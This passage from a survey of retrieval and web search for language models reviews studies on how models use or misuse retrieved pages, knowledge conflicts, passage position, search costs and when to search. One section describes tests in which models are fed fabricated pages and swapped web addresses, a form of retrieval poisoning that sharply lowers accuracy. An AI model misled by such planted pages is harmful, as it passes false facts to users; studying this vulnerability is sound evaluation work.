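Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using retrieved text rather than finding it, and that retrieval often makes them less accurate. A smaller model, with 360 million parameters, gained nothing from retrieval.

The oracle passages are the weakest part of this argument. Pandey chose them by searching for the answer's exact words, a method that disagreed with the human labels on about a fifth of Joren and colleagues' examples. For a question about which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage containing "Denmark" would qualify, even one about Danish football. Although some facts appear in many articles, a large share of the passages probably contained the answer by coincidence. A collection of this size, a random 2% of Wikipedia's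 articles, would include the main article on a given subject only about one time in fifty, yet Pandey found a matching passage for three quarters of the questions.

If so, some of the failures were reasonable responses. One model, asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, replied that it could not tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name, but a passage can mention Lloyd Webber without mentioning the musical. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures with oracle passages. Poor oracle passages would also explain why the two smaller models in the table did not have significantly fewer losses with oracle passages than with ordinary search. Pandey attributes this to the mere presence of extra text.

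The scoring exaggerates the problem too. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal a listed answer, so a model that correctly dated the Eiffel Tower in a full sentence got no credit. Counting such replies would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The same rule inflates the losses. A question counts as known only if the model gave the bare answer closed-book, and if it then reads a passage and gives the same answer in a sentence, that answer is scored as lost.

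Sorting the questions by a single closed-book run inflates the losses further. Suppose a model gets a certain question right on 70% of attempts. If it gets the question right in the sorting run, the question counts as known, but the model would still get it wrong 30% of the time on a second closed-book run. Similarly, it would get some of the missed questions right on a second run. This problem affects the loss rates of 42–64% but not the net change of −3.0 points, which is the difference in accuracy between two runs.

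Pandey also ran the Qwen models with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which may have made them worse at using the passages. To check this, Pandey gave 200 of the Natural Questions to an uncompressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Its score also fell, from 24.0% closed-book to 17.5% with the embedding search. But the answer's words appeared in the first five passages from that search for only 28% of Natural Questions items, so the model usually received insufficient text.

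Other studies show small models gaining a lot from retrieved text. In Wu and colleagues' test, the Llama 3 model's score rose from 22.8% to 80.5% when it was given the correct excerpt, though the questions were easier than most because GPT-4o had written each one from the excerpt. The Mistral model that Joren and colleagues used improved its score from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue, even though much of its context was insufficient. Gu and colleagues' 2.2-billion-parameter models doubled their scores with gold passages under strict scoring. The Llama and Mistral results show that models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can use a passage that answers the question.

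Pandey's evidence is more convincing for cases where the passages don't help. In a 200-question trial, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without retrieved passages and 12.0% with them. Telling it to use the passages only if they helped, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, raised the score to just 12.5%. Small models seem to have trouble ignoring useless text, even when the prompt allows it.

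### Strong models with live search

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied much stronger models with live web search. Their test suite, TREK, has 144 questions about facts that change quickly. Of these, 49 come from FreshQA, 31 from a test of agentic search called InfoDeepSeek, and 64 from SealQA, whose makers kept revising each question until leading models failed it. All 13 models did better with search when they used their usual tools, but the gains varied widely.

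| Model | Closed-book (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 11.8 | 16.0 |

GPT-5.4's gain depended on its built-in search tool. It scored 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both below its closed-book score. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved with both tools, to 40.3% with Tavily and 31.9% with DuckDuckGo. It had answered far fewer questions correctly without search, so there were fewer correct answers that searching could turn wrong.

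GPT-5.4's accuracy fell with Tavily only on the InfoDeepSeek questions, where it got 6 of 31 right instead of 17. It got 53 of the other 113 questions right with either tool. So the result is evidence of a problem with one kind of question more than with outside search tools in general. Selvam and Ghosh found almost no difference in accuracy between three outside tools, but did not compare them with the built-in one. GPT-5.4 may also use its built-in tool better because of how OpenAI trained it.

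Hu and colleagues put each wrong answer through two tests to find out why the search failed. The retrieval test checks whether the model's searches returned the gold pages or other pages with the same facts. If they did not, a judge model decides whether the queries were poor or the search engine missed the pages. In the rerun test, the model answers the question again with only the gold pages. A wrong answer means that it misread them. If the answer is right, the model tries once more with the gold pages and everything else it had retrieved, and a wrong answer then means that the extra material distracted it. The researchers run this second test even when the original search missed the gold pages, so one wrong answer can have two causes.

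Of the GPT-5.4 failures the researchers reviewed, 88.9% involved misreading or distraction and 27.8% a failed search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Most of the reading failures were distraction, which Hu and colleagues call the main bottleneck for strong models on fast-changing facts.

These percentages are based on few cases. Combined with the reported significance tests, they imply 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The grader marked 43 of GPT-5.4's answers wrong, but the reviewers set aside those where the reference answer was out of date or the grader had made a mistake, so the model's true accuracy is probably well above 70.1%. Each rerun was also done only once, so an answer that changed by chance could count as distraction.

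The finding conflicts with BrowseComp-Plus, where search was the main obstacle and models did far better once they had the right documents. The difference is probably due to the questions. Those in BrowseComp-Plus are about obscure facts with fixed answers, so the right page is hard to find. Pages about a fast-changing fact are easy to find but contradict one another, because old versions stay online. The finding also applies to models with a good search tool. With a worse one, more of the failures would presumably come from not finding the right pages.

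### What distracts a model

Hu and colleagues illustrate distraction with the record for most Grammy awards for Album of the Year, which honors engineers as well as performers. Two engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, shared the record with four wins each until February 2024, when Ghenea won again. Four kinds of page could lead a model to the wrong answer:

- An outdated page from before February 2024 reports the tie.
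- An off-target page from 2026 reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists. This is true, but it answers a narrower question.
- A republished page repeats the old tie under a 2026 date.
- A fabricated page from 2026 gives the record to John Hanes, with six wins.

A model that always trusts the newest page would avoid the outdated one and could fall for any of the others. In two earlier tests, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the gold page, so a model could do well by checking dates alone. Hu and colleagues built a harder test from their 144 questions, with fixed documents and no live search. Each question came with its gold pages and up to 20 others. These are the scores in percent:

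| Pages in the context | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Gold and outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Republished and fabricated pages included, web addresses shown | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

All the versions with misleading pages had a similar number and length of documents, so the differences come mainly from the kind of page. Even with gold pages alone, the models missed about 30% of the questions. Some of these misses are misreadings, but others may come from outdated reference answers that Hu and colleagues carried over from the original tests.

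The third row is closest to an ordinary search, since all its pages are real. GPT-5.4 mini loses 15 points there and Qwen loses 8. The last two rows are closer to a deliberate attack, with up to ten doctored pages per question. Those pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info, and hiding the addresses lowered both models' scores by another 8 or 9 points. When the researchers swapped addresses between gold and doctored pages, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Models apparently rely heavily on addresses to decide which page to trust. With the addresses hidden, a fabricated page differs from a gold page only in a few details, but two people who checked 30 of the questions could still identify the right answer each time.

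Asking GPT-5.4 mini to pick out the relevant and reliable documents before answering raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6% when the context included doctored pages with visible addresses. With only real pages, its score dropped from 55.6% to 52.8%, perhaps because the model sometimes discarded a page it needed.

### When the page contradicts the weights

A knowledge conflict can arise between a retrieved page and the model's weights, as well as between pages. Wu and colleagues tested this by altering the answers in their excerpts, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults, which the original page gave as 30 milligrams. Without the page, GPT-4o answered 20. It switched to 30 when the page gave 30, and to 45 when an altered page gave 45. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300, it kept its answer of 20.

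The table covers conflicts in which either the page or the model's closed-book answer was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

| Model | Followed a correct page (%) | Followed a wrong page (%) | Kept its own correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 | 32.7 |
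| Llama 3, 8B | 79.3 | 52.9 | 20.8 |

All four models usually accepted a correction, but they differed greatly in how often they accepted an error. GPT-4o, the best general model of the group at the time, gave up its own correct answer about twice as often as Claude 3 Opus. Models adopted the page's value less often when it was further from their closed-book answer and when they were more confident in that answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence, the rate of adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 followed the page more when told to adhere to it strictly than when told to use its own judgment.

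Which habit is better depends on how often the pages are correct. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right in each conflict, and the page is right half the time. At the rates in the table, Claude 3 Opus would choose correctly 74% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, while a model that always copied the page would score 50%. If the page were right 95% of the time, copying would score 95% and Claude 3 Opus 89%. Copying would be more accurate than Claude 3 Opus when more than about 86% of conflicting pages are right, and more accurate than GPT-4o when more than 77% are.

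Wu and colleagues made most of their pages wrong on purpose, so skepticism helps a model more on their test than it would in ordinary searching. In the Eskerby example, a current page about Mayor Holt would contradict the weights of a model trained before the election. The model should follow that page, but not a joke page that gives the mayor's age as 270. A fixed rule can't handle both cases, so the model has to weigh how plausible the page is and whether the fact could have changed since training.

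One remedy is to have the model answer both with and without the page, then keep the answer in which it is more confident. Confidence tends to be higher when the model has a page to copy from, so Wu and colleagues compared each answer's score with the usual range for answers given the same way, with or without a page. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also wrongly kept its own answer more often (8.5%, up from 2.1%).

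Adding more documents had a similar effect, making both correct and wrong pages less influential. With four related documents beside the altered one, GPT-4o followed wrong pages 38% of the time instead of 58%, but Claude 3 Opus followed correct pages 78% of the time instead of 90%.

### Position and length

The order of the passages can matter as well as their content. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the middle, it scored lower than it did with none.

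Giving the model more passages also brought diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues used real search results, going from 20 passages to 50 improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 points, even though the larger set included more passages that contained answers.

In later tests on longer inputs, models often did worse with text at the beginning than with text in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) found this using inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and models generally did best with the text nearest the end. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) used questions about obscure facts that the models could answer only with the right Wikipedia page. Models neglected the middle mostly in shorter inputs. In longer ones, accuracy fell as the right page moved toward the beginning.

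Some newer models show little or no position effect on simple questions. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found none for simple factual questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even near the limit of its context. When Hu and colleagues moved the gold pages among outdated ones, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 60.9%. Changing the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 had no clear effect either. These checks used only 64 questions, so they could have missed a difference of several points, but not one as large as Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

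The effects of position and length are easy to confuse with those of other causes. If researchers shorten a context by cutting text, they may also cut the answer, and the drop in accuracy then has nothing to do with length. Models may use the middle of a long context less well than the ends, but *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that this does not justify deleting the middle, since the answer may be there.

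*Mixing Matters* (2026) tested the effect of position by moving the gold passage through ten places while keeping the question, the nine other passages and the total length the same. It also included one run without the gold passage and one with only the gold passage. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) varied the gold passage's position and the number of passages separately. With the gold passage first, going from 10 passages to 30 barely changed accuracy, while moving it among 20 passages had a larger effect. The position test used only 40 questions, and the result covers one model.

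Distraction by other passages may explain part of the position effect. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models on questions about images, with ten retrieved text passages for each question. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% when the gold passage, the one containing the answer, came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. A 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap. As the gold passage moved from first to last, the larger model's rate of errors copied from another passage rose from 20.8% to 41.8%. It usually copied from one of the two passages that the retriever had ranked highest. Moving the gold passage down leaves a plausible wrong passage at the top, so a reranker that puts the gold passage first can reduce both the position effect and the distraction.

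## What retrieval and search cost

Even when retrieval improves an answer, the improvement may cost more than it is worth. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) separates the one-time cost of computing embeddings for a collection, which grows with the number of documents, from the recurring cost of answering, which grows with the number of questions. The size of the collection hardly affects the cost of answering, because the model reads only the retrieved passages.

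### Setup and running costs

Computing embeddings is cheap. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices as $0.02 per million tokens for a small embedding model and $0.13 for a large one. Embedding a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20 with the small model and $130 with the large one. The developer also has to store the index, either on its own hardware at a fixed cost or in space rented from a provider. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first gigabyte, plus $2.50 per 1,000 searches of the stored files, according to its *Flagship models* price list of November 21, 2026.

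With web search, the developer doesn't have to build an index but pays for every call. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches. In October 2026, Google charged $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month and billed each query separately when one request led to several.

Tokens often cost more than the searches themselves. The provider charges for search results as input tokens. During an agentic search, earlier results stay in the context, so the developer pays for them again at each step. The model's queries and reasoning count as output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on the current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

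Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores its processed version of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), this works only for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens at OpenAI and Anthropic, or 4,096 at Google, and the savings grow with prompt length.

### One question at November 2026 prices

The Eskerby question shows how these charges add up. Suppose the instructions and the question take 1,500 tokens and the answer takes 300. Retrieval from the developer's own index adds five passages of 500 tokens. Each web search adds 2,500 tokens of results, which is Anthropic's *Pricing* estimate for an average web page, and the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and query before it. With ten searches, the model processes its growing context eleven times:

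11 × 1,500 + 2,700 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165,000 input tokens

On November 25, 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. Its cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, cost $0.10 and $0.50. At those prices, 1,000 such questions would cost:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
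| Closed-book | $24 | $0.30 |
| One retrieval from the developer's own index | $44 | $0.55 |
| One web search | $76 | $11 |
| Ten web searches, no caching | $1,512 | $118 |
| Ten web searches, with caching | $504 | $106 |

The retrieval row leaves out the cost of running the index. Without caching, ten searches with Fable cost 63 times as much as a closed-book answer, mostly because the model rereads the same results. Caching lowers this to 21 times. For Haiku, caching hardly matters, because the search fee, which a cheaper model doesn't reduce, accounts for $100 of the $106.

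These figures will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the previous version at $10 and $50 per million tokens, a quarter more than version 5.2, and Google has announced that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027.

Whether searching is worth the money depends on how many more answers it gets right:

value of a right answer > extra cost per question / gain in accuracy

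The gain from searching is the share of answers it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. Ten cached searches with Fable cost 48 cents more than answering closed-book. If the closed-book model has no chance of getting Eskerby's mayor right and searching nearly always succeeds, a right answer needs to be worth only about 48 cents to justify the searches. If searching raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, a right answer needs to be worth $9.60. When a wrong answer does damage, the value of a right answer includes avoiding that damage.

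### Web search on dangerous-goods rules

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain and the cost of looking things up. The code sets out how ships must carry explosives, poisons, lithium batteries and other hazardous cargo. Its central table, the Dangerous Goods List, has more than 3,000 entries, each giving details such as a substance's official shipping name, hazard class and packing instructions. The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells training and compliance software for this trade, built a test of 1,678 questions from the company's existing training material and its copy of the list. They tested 13 models in April and May 2026.

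One study tested web search on three small commercial models, with reasoning off or at its minimum, using two sets of questions. One set had 485 lookups in a list of numbered substances, such as finding the official name for UN0004 (ammonium picrate). The other had 520 multiple-choice questions from training courses. The scores give more weight to the fields and topics that experts considered important.

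| Model | Questions | Closed-book (%) | With search (%) | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Lookup | 32.2 | 81.9 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Lookup | 67.9 | 87.8 | about 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lookup | 63.7 | 69.3 | 538 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Multiple choice | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Multiple choice | 65.9 | 72.2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multiple choice | 57.9 | 51.0 | 194 |

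Search raised all three models' lookup scores, by 25 points on average, but left their average multiple-choice score unchanged. Thomas and colleagues suggest that retrieval adds little when a question mainly requires reasoning about answers already given. Another possible reason is that the full code is sold in paid editions, so a search may find entries from the list more easily than the rules for applying them. The researchers ran each question only once, so some of Claude's 7-point loss and Gemini's 6-point gain on multiple choice may be due to chance.

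The multipliers give a rough price per extra right answer. GPT-5.4 Mini cost $0.14 per 1,000 questions closed-book, so a 45-fold increase brings it to about $6.30. For that money it got almost 500 more lookups right, at just over a cent each. Claude's cost rose from $0.70 to about $377 for 56 more right answers, or about $6.70 each. At nearly 38 cents a question, Claude probably ran several searches and read long results. These prices are approximate because the closed-book costs are averages over all four parts of the test, not just lookups.

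A correct shipping name is easily worth a cent. Even $6.70 is little compared with the cost of a fire at sea, but a shipping company can get the same answer for less, for example by buying the code and looking up the number. On multiple choice, the searches that GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude made weren't worth any money, because their scores did not improve.

Gemini's multiplier needs more caution. Flash-Lite cost $0.04 per 1,000 questions closed-book. At $14 per 1,000 searches, one paid search per question would have multiplied that by about 350. Thomas and colleagues suggest that Google served the results from a cache or at very low cost. Google's free monthly allowance could also explain the lower multiplier, in which case a company that asks many questions would pay far more.

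Spending the money on more reasoning instead had nearly the opposite effect. With high reasoning and no search, GPT-5.4 Mini cost about $26 per 1,000 questions and scored only 46.4% on lookups. On multiple choice, low reasoning raised its score from 53.6% to 71.0% for about $2. Reasoning helps a model use what it knows, but the model needs an outside source for a four-digit code it doesn't know.

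### A small model that searches or a large one that doesn't

The same study lets us compare small models that searched with larger ones that answered lookup questions closed-book. The search costs are again estimates from the multipliers.

| Model | Lookups correct (%) | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with search | 87.8 | under $0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with search | 81.9 | about $6.30 |
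| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search | 69.3 | about $377 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning, closed-book | 89.4 | $4.00 |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning, closed-book | 81.2 | $11.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning, closed-book | 77.5 | $1.34 |

The results differ by provider. OpenAI's small model matched the large one at about half the price. Anthropic's large model was better than the small one with search and hundreds of times cheaper. Google's small model nearly matched its large one at a tiny fraction of the cost, but one search per question at the full fee would raise its cost to about $14, more than three times that of the large model. Thomas and colleagues recommend small models with search for lookups, but whether that advice holds depends heavily on the search fee and the number of searches.

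On multiple choice, the large models won easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.4% closed-book at low reasoning, while Flash-Lite reached only 72.2% with search.

Large models did well on lookups partly because the list is old, stable and widely copied. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 89.6% on lookups overall and only 51.5% on stowage codes. These codes set conditions for where on the ship a substance may go, and they probably appear less often in training text than hazard classes do.

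The case for a small model with search is stronger on fast-changing facts. In Hu and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with search beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answering without search, though it did not beat GPT-5.4 under the same condition. Large models can also gain from retrieval, so the cheapest adequate system may be a large model that searches occasionally. Gu and colleagues, using a judge model to grade answers, found that providing a passage containing the answer multiplied accuracy by an average of 2.4 for their smallest nanochat models and 1.9 for their largest.

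### Retrieval or the whole collection

If a collection is small enough, the developer can skip retrieval and put all of it into the context, an approach called long-context prompting. Most of Anthropic's current models accept up to a million tokens, roughly the length of eight or ten novels.

The best argument for putting whole documents in the context is that it removes the risk of a retriever missing a relevant passage. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with retrieval on 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. Some questions require the model to combine facts from different parts of a manual, such as what happens when a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop and its safety limit is 200. With all three manuals in the context, GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano answered 73.1% correctly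 on average, compared with 65.4% when OpenAI's embedding search supplied the passages. Long-context prompting used about 248,000 input tokens per question instead of about 8,400, and cost 26 times as much.

At the mini model's price of $0.75 per million input tokens, reading the manuals cost about 19 cents per question and reading the retrieved passages cost 0.6 cents. Reading the manuals raised the model's accuracy by 8.7 points, so each extra right answer cost about $2. A factory might pay that to prevent an injury. But the test had only 162 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and a better retriever might achieve much of it for less. Switching from keyword search to embedding search raised the mini model's score by 5 points.

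Zahn and Chana provide stronger evidence that a model can use a nearly full context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts about drugs in its context, which filled 97.5% of the space. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 0% at 3,000 facts. Each fact was a single statement, and each question identified exactly one of them, so the task was easier than finding an answer in ordinary prose, and models often use long texts less reliably.

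Retrieval is useful because a large set of facts may not fit in a model's context, and including them all is expensive. At 8,000 facts, the prompt exceeded Claude's context limit and the request failed. At 7,000, each question cost $0.57, compared with $0.002 when software looked up the relevant fact and supplied only that. Retrieval can also be faster. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) measured an average of 4.6 seconds per question with 5,000 facts in the context and about 0.2 seconds with only the retrieved ones.

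Caching changes this comparison. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, modeled the cost of asking repeated questions about a long chat history. One system kept the whole history in the context. The other used a cheap model to extract facts from it once, then retrieved up to 20 of them for each question. The totals for *N* questions are:

whole history = first reading + (*N* − 1) × cached reading

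extracted facts = extraction + *N* × reading the retrieved facts

For a history of about 100,000 tokens, with a 90% discount on cached text, the second system became cheaper after about ten questions and was 26% cheaper after twenty. But it was less accurate, scoring 49.0% on the LongMemEval test, compared with 82.4% for the same model with the full history. Extraction had shrunk each history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,909, which removed many details before any search began. A system that retrieved passages from the original text would not lose those details this way. Even with the full history, though, gpt-oss-120b scored only 48.2%.

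Discounts have since grown. Anthropic now charges a fortieth of the normal input price to read cached text with Fable 5.2. For many questions about one collection, the input cost per 1,000 questions would be:

| Collection (tokens) | Whole collection, no caching | Whole collection, from cache | Retrieving 8,400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $200 | $5 | $67 |
| 100,000 | $800 | $20 | $67 |
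| 250,000 | $2,000 | $50 | $67 |
| 1,000,000 | $8,000 | $200 | $67 |

Without caching, retrieval costs less as soon as the collection is longer than the passages it returns. With caching, the two cost the same when

collection size = retrieved tokens × normal input price / cached price

For Fable 5.2 and 8,400 retrieved tokens, that is 336,000 tokens. The figure is 168,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached text, and 84,000 for models that charge a tenth. If the retriever returns only 2,500 tokens, Fable's figure falls to 100,000.

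These thresholds assume that the service is busy. Storing a 250,000-token collection in Fable's cache for an hour costs $4. If the developer had to pay this every hour, caching would cost less than retrieval only above about 230 questions an hour. For a 100,000-token collection, the threshold would be about 34. For a workshop that asks three questions a day about its manuals, retrieval is far cheaper, though at that volume a wrong answer may matter more than the annual bill for either method.

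A busy service with fewer than about 100,000 tokens of stable documents can reasonably put everything in the context. Above a million tokens, retrieval is the only option for most current models. Between those sizes, the choice depends on traffic, the cache discount and how often the retriever misses relevant text.

### Keeping the system running

An index also needs maintenance. Embeddings from different models can't be compared, and even two versions of the same model can turn the same text into vectors that point in different directions, so a developer who changes the embedding model must embed every document again. Re-embedding a million documents costs little more than embedding them the first time. Re-embedding a billion documents of 1,000 tokens would cost $20,000 or $130,000 at the prices above, and *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* estimates that it would take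 days on powerful hardware.

*Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes several ways to switch to a new embedding model. The developer can build a complete new index before switching, which gives the best results but requires all the computing at once. Running the old and new indexes side by side allows a gradual switch but requires storing and searching both. The developer can also re-embed documents slowly in the background, but then the index holds a mixture of incompatible embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* proposes converting each new query into a form that works with the old embeddings. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) reports that this preserves 95–99% of the recall of full re-embedding, but argues that reusing the old index only postpones the re-embedding if the developer eventually wants to move completely to the new model.

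An index needs more frequent work when its documents change. The dangerous-goods code gets a new amendment every two years, and for one year in each cycle shippers may follow either the old version or the new one. The next overlap begins on January 1, 2027. An index for shippers must then hold both versions, label each passage with its amendment, and remove the old version when it expires. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the last amendment changed less than 0.5% of the text, so most passages will appear in two nearly identical versions, which embedding search is bad at telling apart.

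Private collections also need access controls. Suppose Eskerby's council indexes its staff files. A payroll clerk is allowed to read salary records but a town planner isn't, so the index needs an up-to-date copy of everyone's permissions. If the software finds the five best passages and then removes the forbidden ones, the planner may get nothing, even if the sixth-best passage was permitted. Filtering before the search avoids this but makes the index more complicated. Permissions also complicate long-context prompting, because users with different permissions can't share one cached collection.

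Deleting a file also takes extra work, because its text may remain in the index, a cached prompt or a saved summary, and the developer has to clear each one. On the open web, other people decide when to change or delete pages. A search that once worked may later fail, and the developer may learn of it only from a user's complaint.

This makes live search hard to test, because a score can change even when the model stays the same. Developers can save every page a model reads and check them later, but a new model may write different queries that lead to pages nobody saved. Using a fixed collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, makes the test repeatable but can't detect a decline in the live search service. A developer who depends on a live service therefore needs both kinds of test and has to keep the live test's answers up to date.

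## How models decide whether to search

A model with a search tool has to decide whether to search before it has seen any results. Ideally, it would search whenever

value of a right answer × (chance of being right with search − chance without) > cost of searching

Rules of this kind go back to Howard's information value theory of 1966, according to *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026).

To apply the rule, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right already. Call this chance *p*. If a search would correct a wrong answer with probability *g* and spoil a right one with probability *l*, the gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is the earlier formula for a whole test applied to a single question. With *c* for the cost of searching and *v* for the value of a right answer, a search is worthwhile when

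*p* < (*g* − *c*/*v*) / (*g* + *l*)

With the rates from the earlier example, 40% for *g* and 10% for *l*, the limit is 80% if searching is free and 70% if a search costs one-twentieth of the value of a right answer.

A low *p* is not enough to justify a search. A model trained before Eskerby's election can't tell from its training who won, but a search can supply the name. No search can supply the name of the mayor in 2075, because nobody knows it yet, so *g* is zero and searching only costs money. The model may be equally uncertain in both cases, but it should search only in the first and say in the second that the answer is unknown. *From Search to Decision* (2026) treats recognizing uncertainty, deciding to retrieve and judging whether retrieval is worth its cost as three separate decisions.

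### Predicting the gain

In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured how well a model can predict what a search will add. They had a DeepSeek model answer 1,632 questions several times without searching and several times with up to three searches. Most of the questions required facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. For example, the model correctly named the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan in one of four attempts without search and in all four with it. Across all questions, search raised the chance of a right answer by an average of 5.7 percentage points, but the gain varied widely (standard deviation 21.4 points).

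Before each question, the researchers also asked a model to forecast its chances of answering correctly with and without search. After they corrected the forecasts using 120 earlier questions, the forecasts separated hard questions from easy ones fairly well but explained none of the variation in the gain from searching. The best of the other methods explained 1.5%, and training on up to 1,100 questions didn't help much. The forecasts didn't distinguish hard questions that a search would settle from those the model gets wrong even with search.

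Ning and colleagues also compared the cost of searching with its value. On a smaller set of 400 questions, allowing search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost 0.58 cents per question. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, the extra accuracy is worth 0.84 cents per question, so searching comes out ahead by an average of 0.26 cents.

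One way to estimate *p* is to have the model answer twice without searching, and search only if the answers differ. The answers agreed 65% of the time. Compared with always searching, this avoided 3,451 tokens of searching per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210 tokens, leaving a net saving of 1,241. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 points, and at the prices above, that loss outweighed the saving.

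These questions are close to a worst case for forecasting, because they concern stable facts and the model already answered most of them correctly. For questions about last week's news, *p* is close to zero and *g* is high, so deciding whether to search is easy if the model recognizes the time frame.

### Questions that nobody can answer

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested the case in which *g* is zero. The researchers, from Apple and Duke University, define over-searching as using a search tool when it can't improve the response. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject.

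| Problem | Unanswerable question | Similar answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined, asked for clarification or expressed serious doubt. It fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. (The researchers give the first average as 54.7%, but the scores they list for the nine models average 53.6%.)

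Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes 3, which has 3 billion parameters and dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight average 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. So search made abstention only a little worse for most of these models. The larger problem is that they tried to answer about half of the unanswerable questions even without it.

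Search results can encourage models to answer unanswerable questions, because people write mostly about what they know. Among the documents that models retrieved for such questions, only 13–22% indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved documents indicated this, compared with only 16–20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. A search can help even with an unanswerable question if it finds a page explaining what is wrong with the question.

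To weigh accuracy against cost, Xie and colleagues introduced a measure called tokens per correctness:

tokens per correctness = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

cost of one question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

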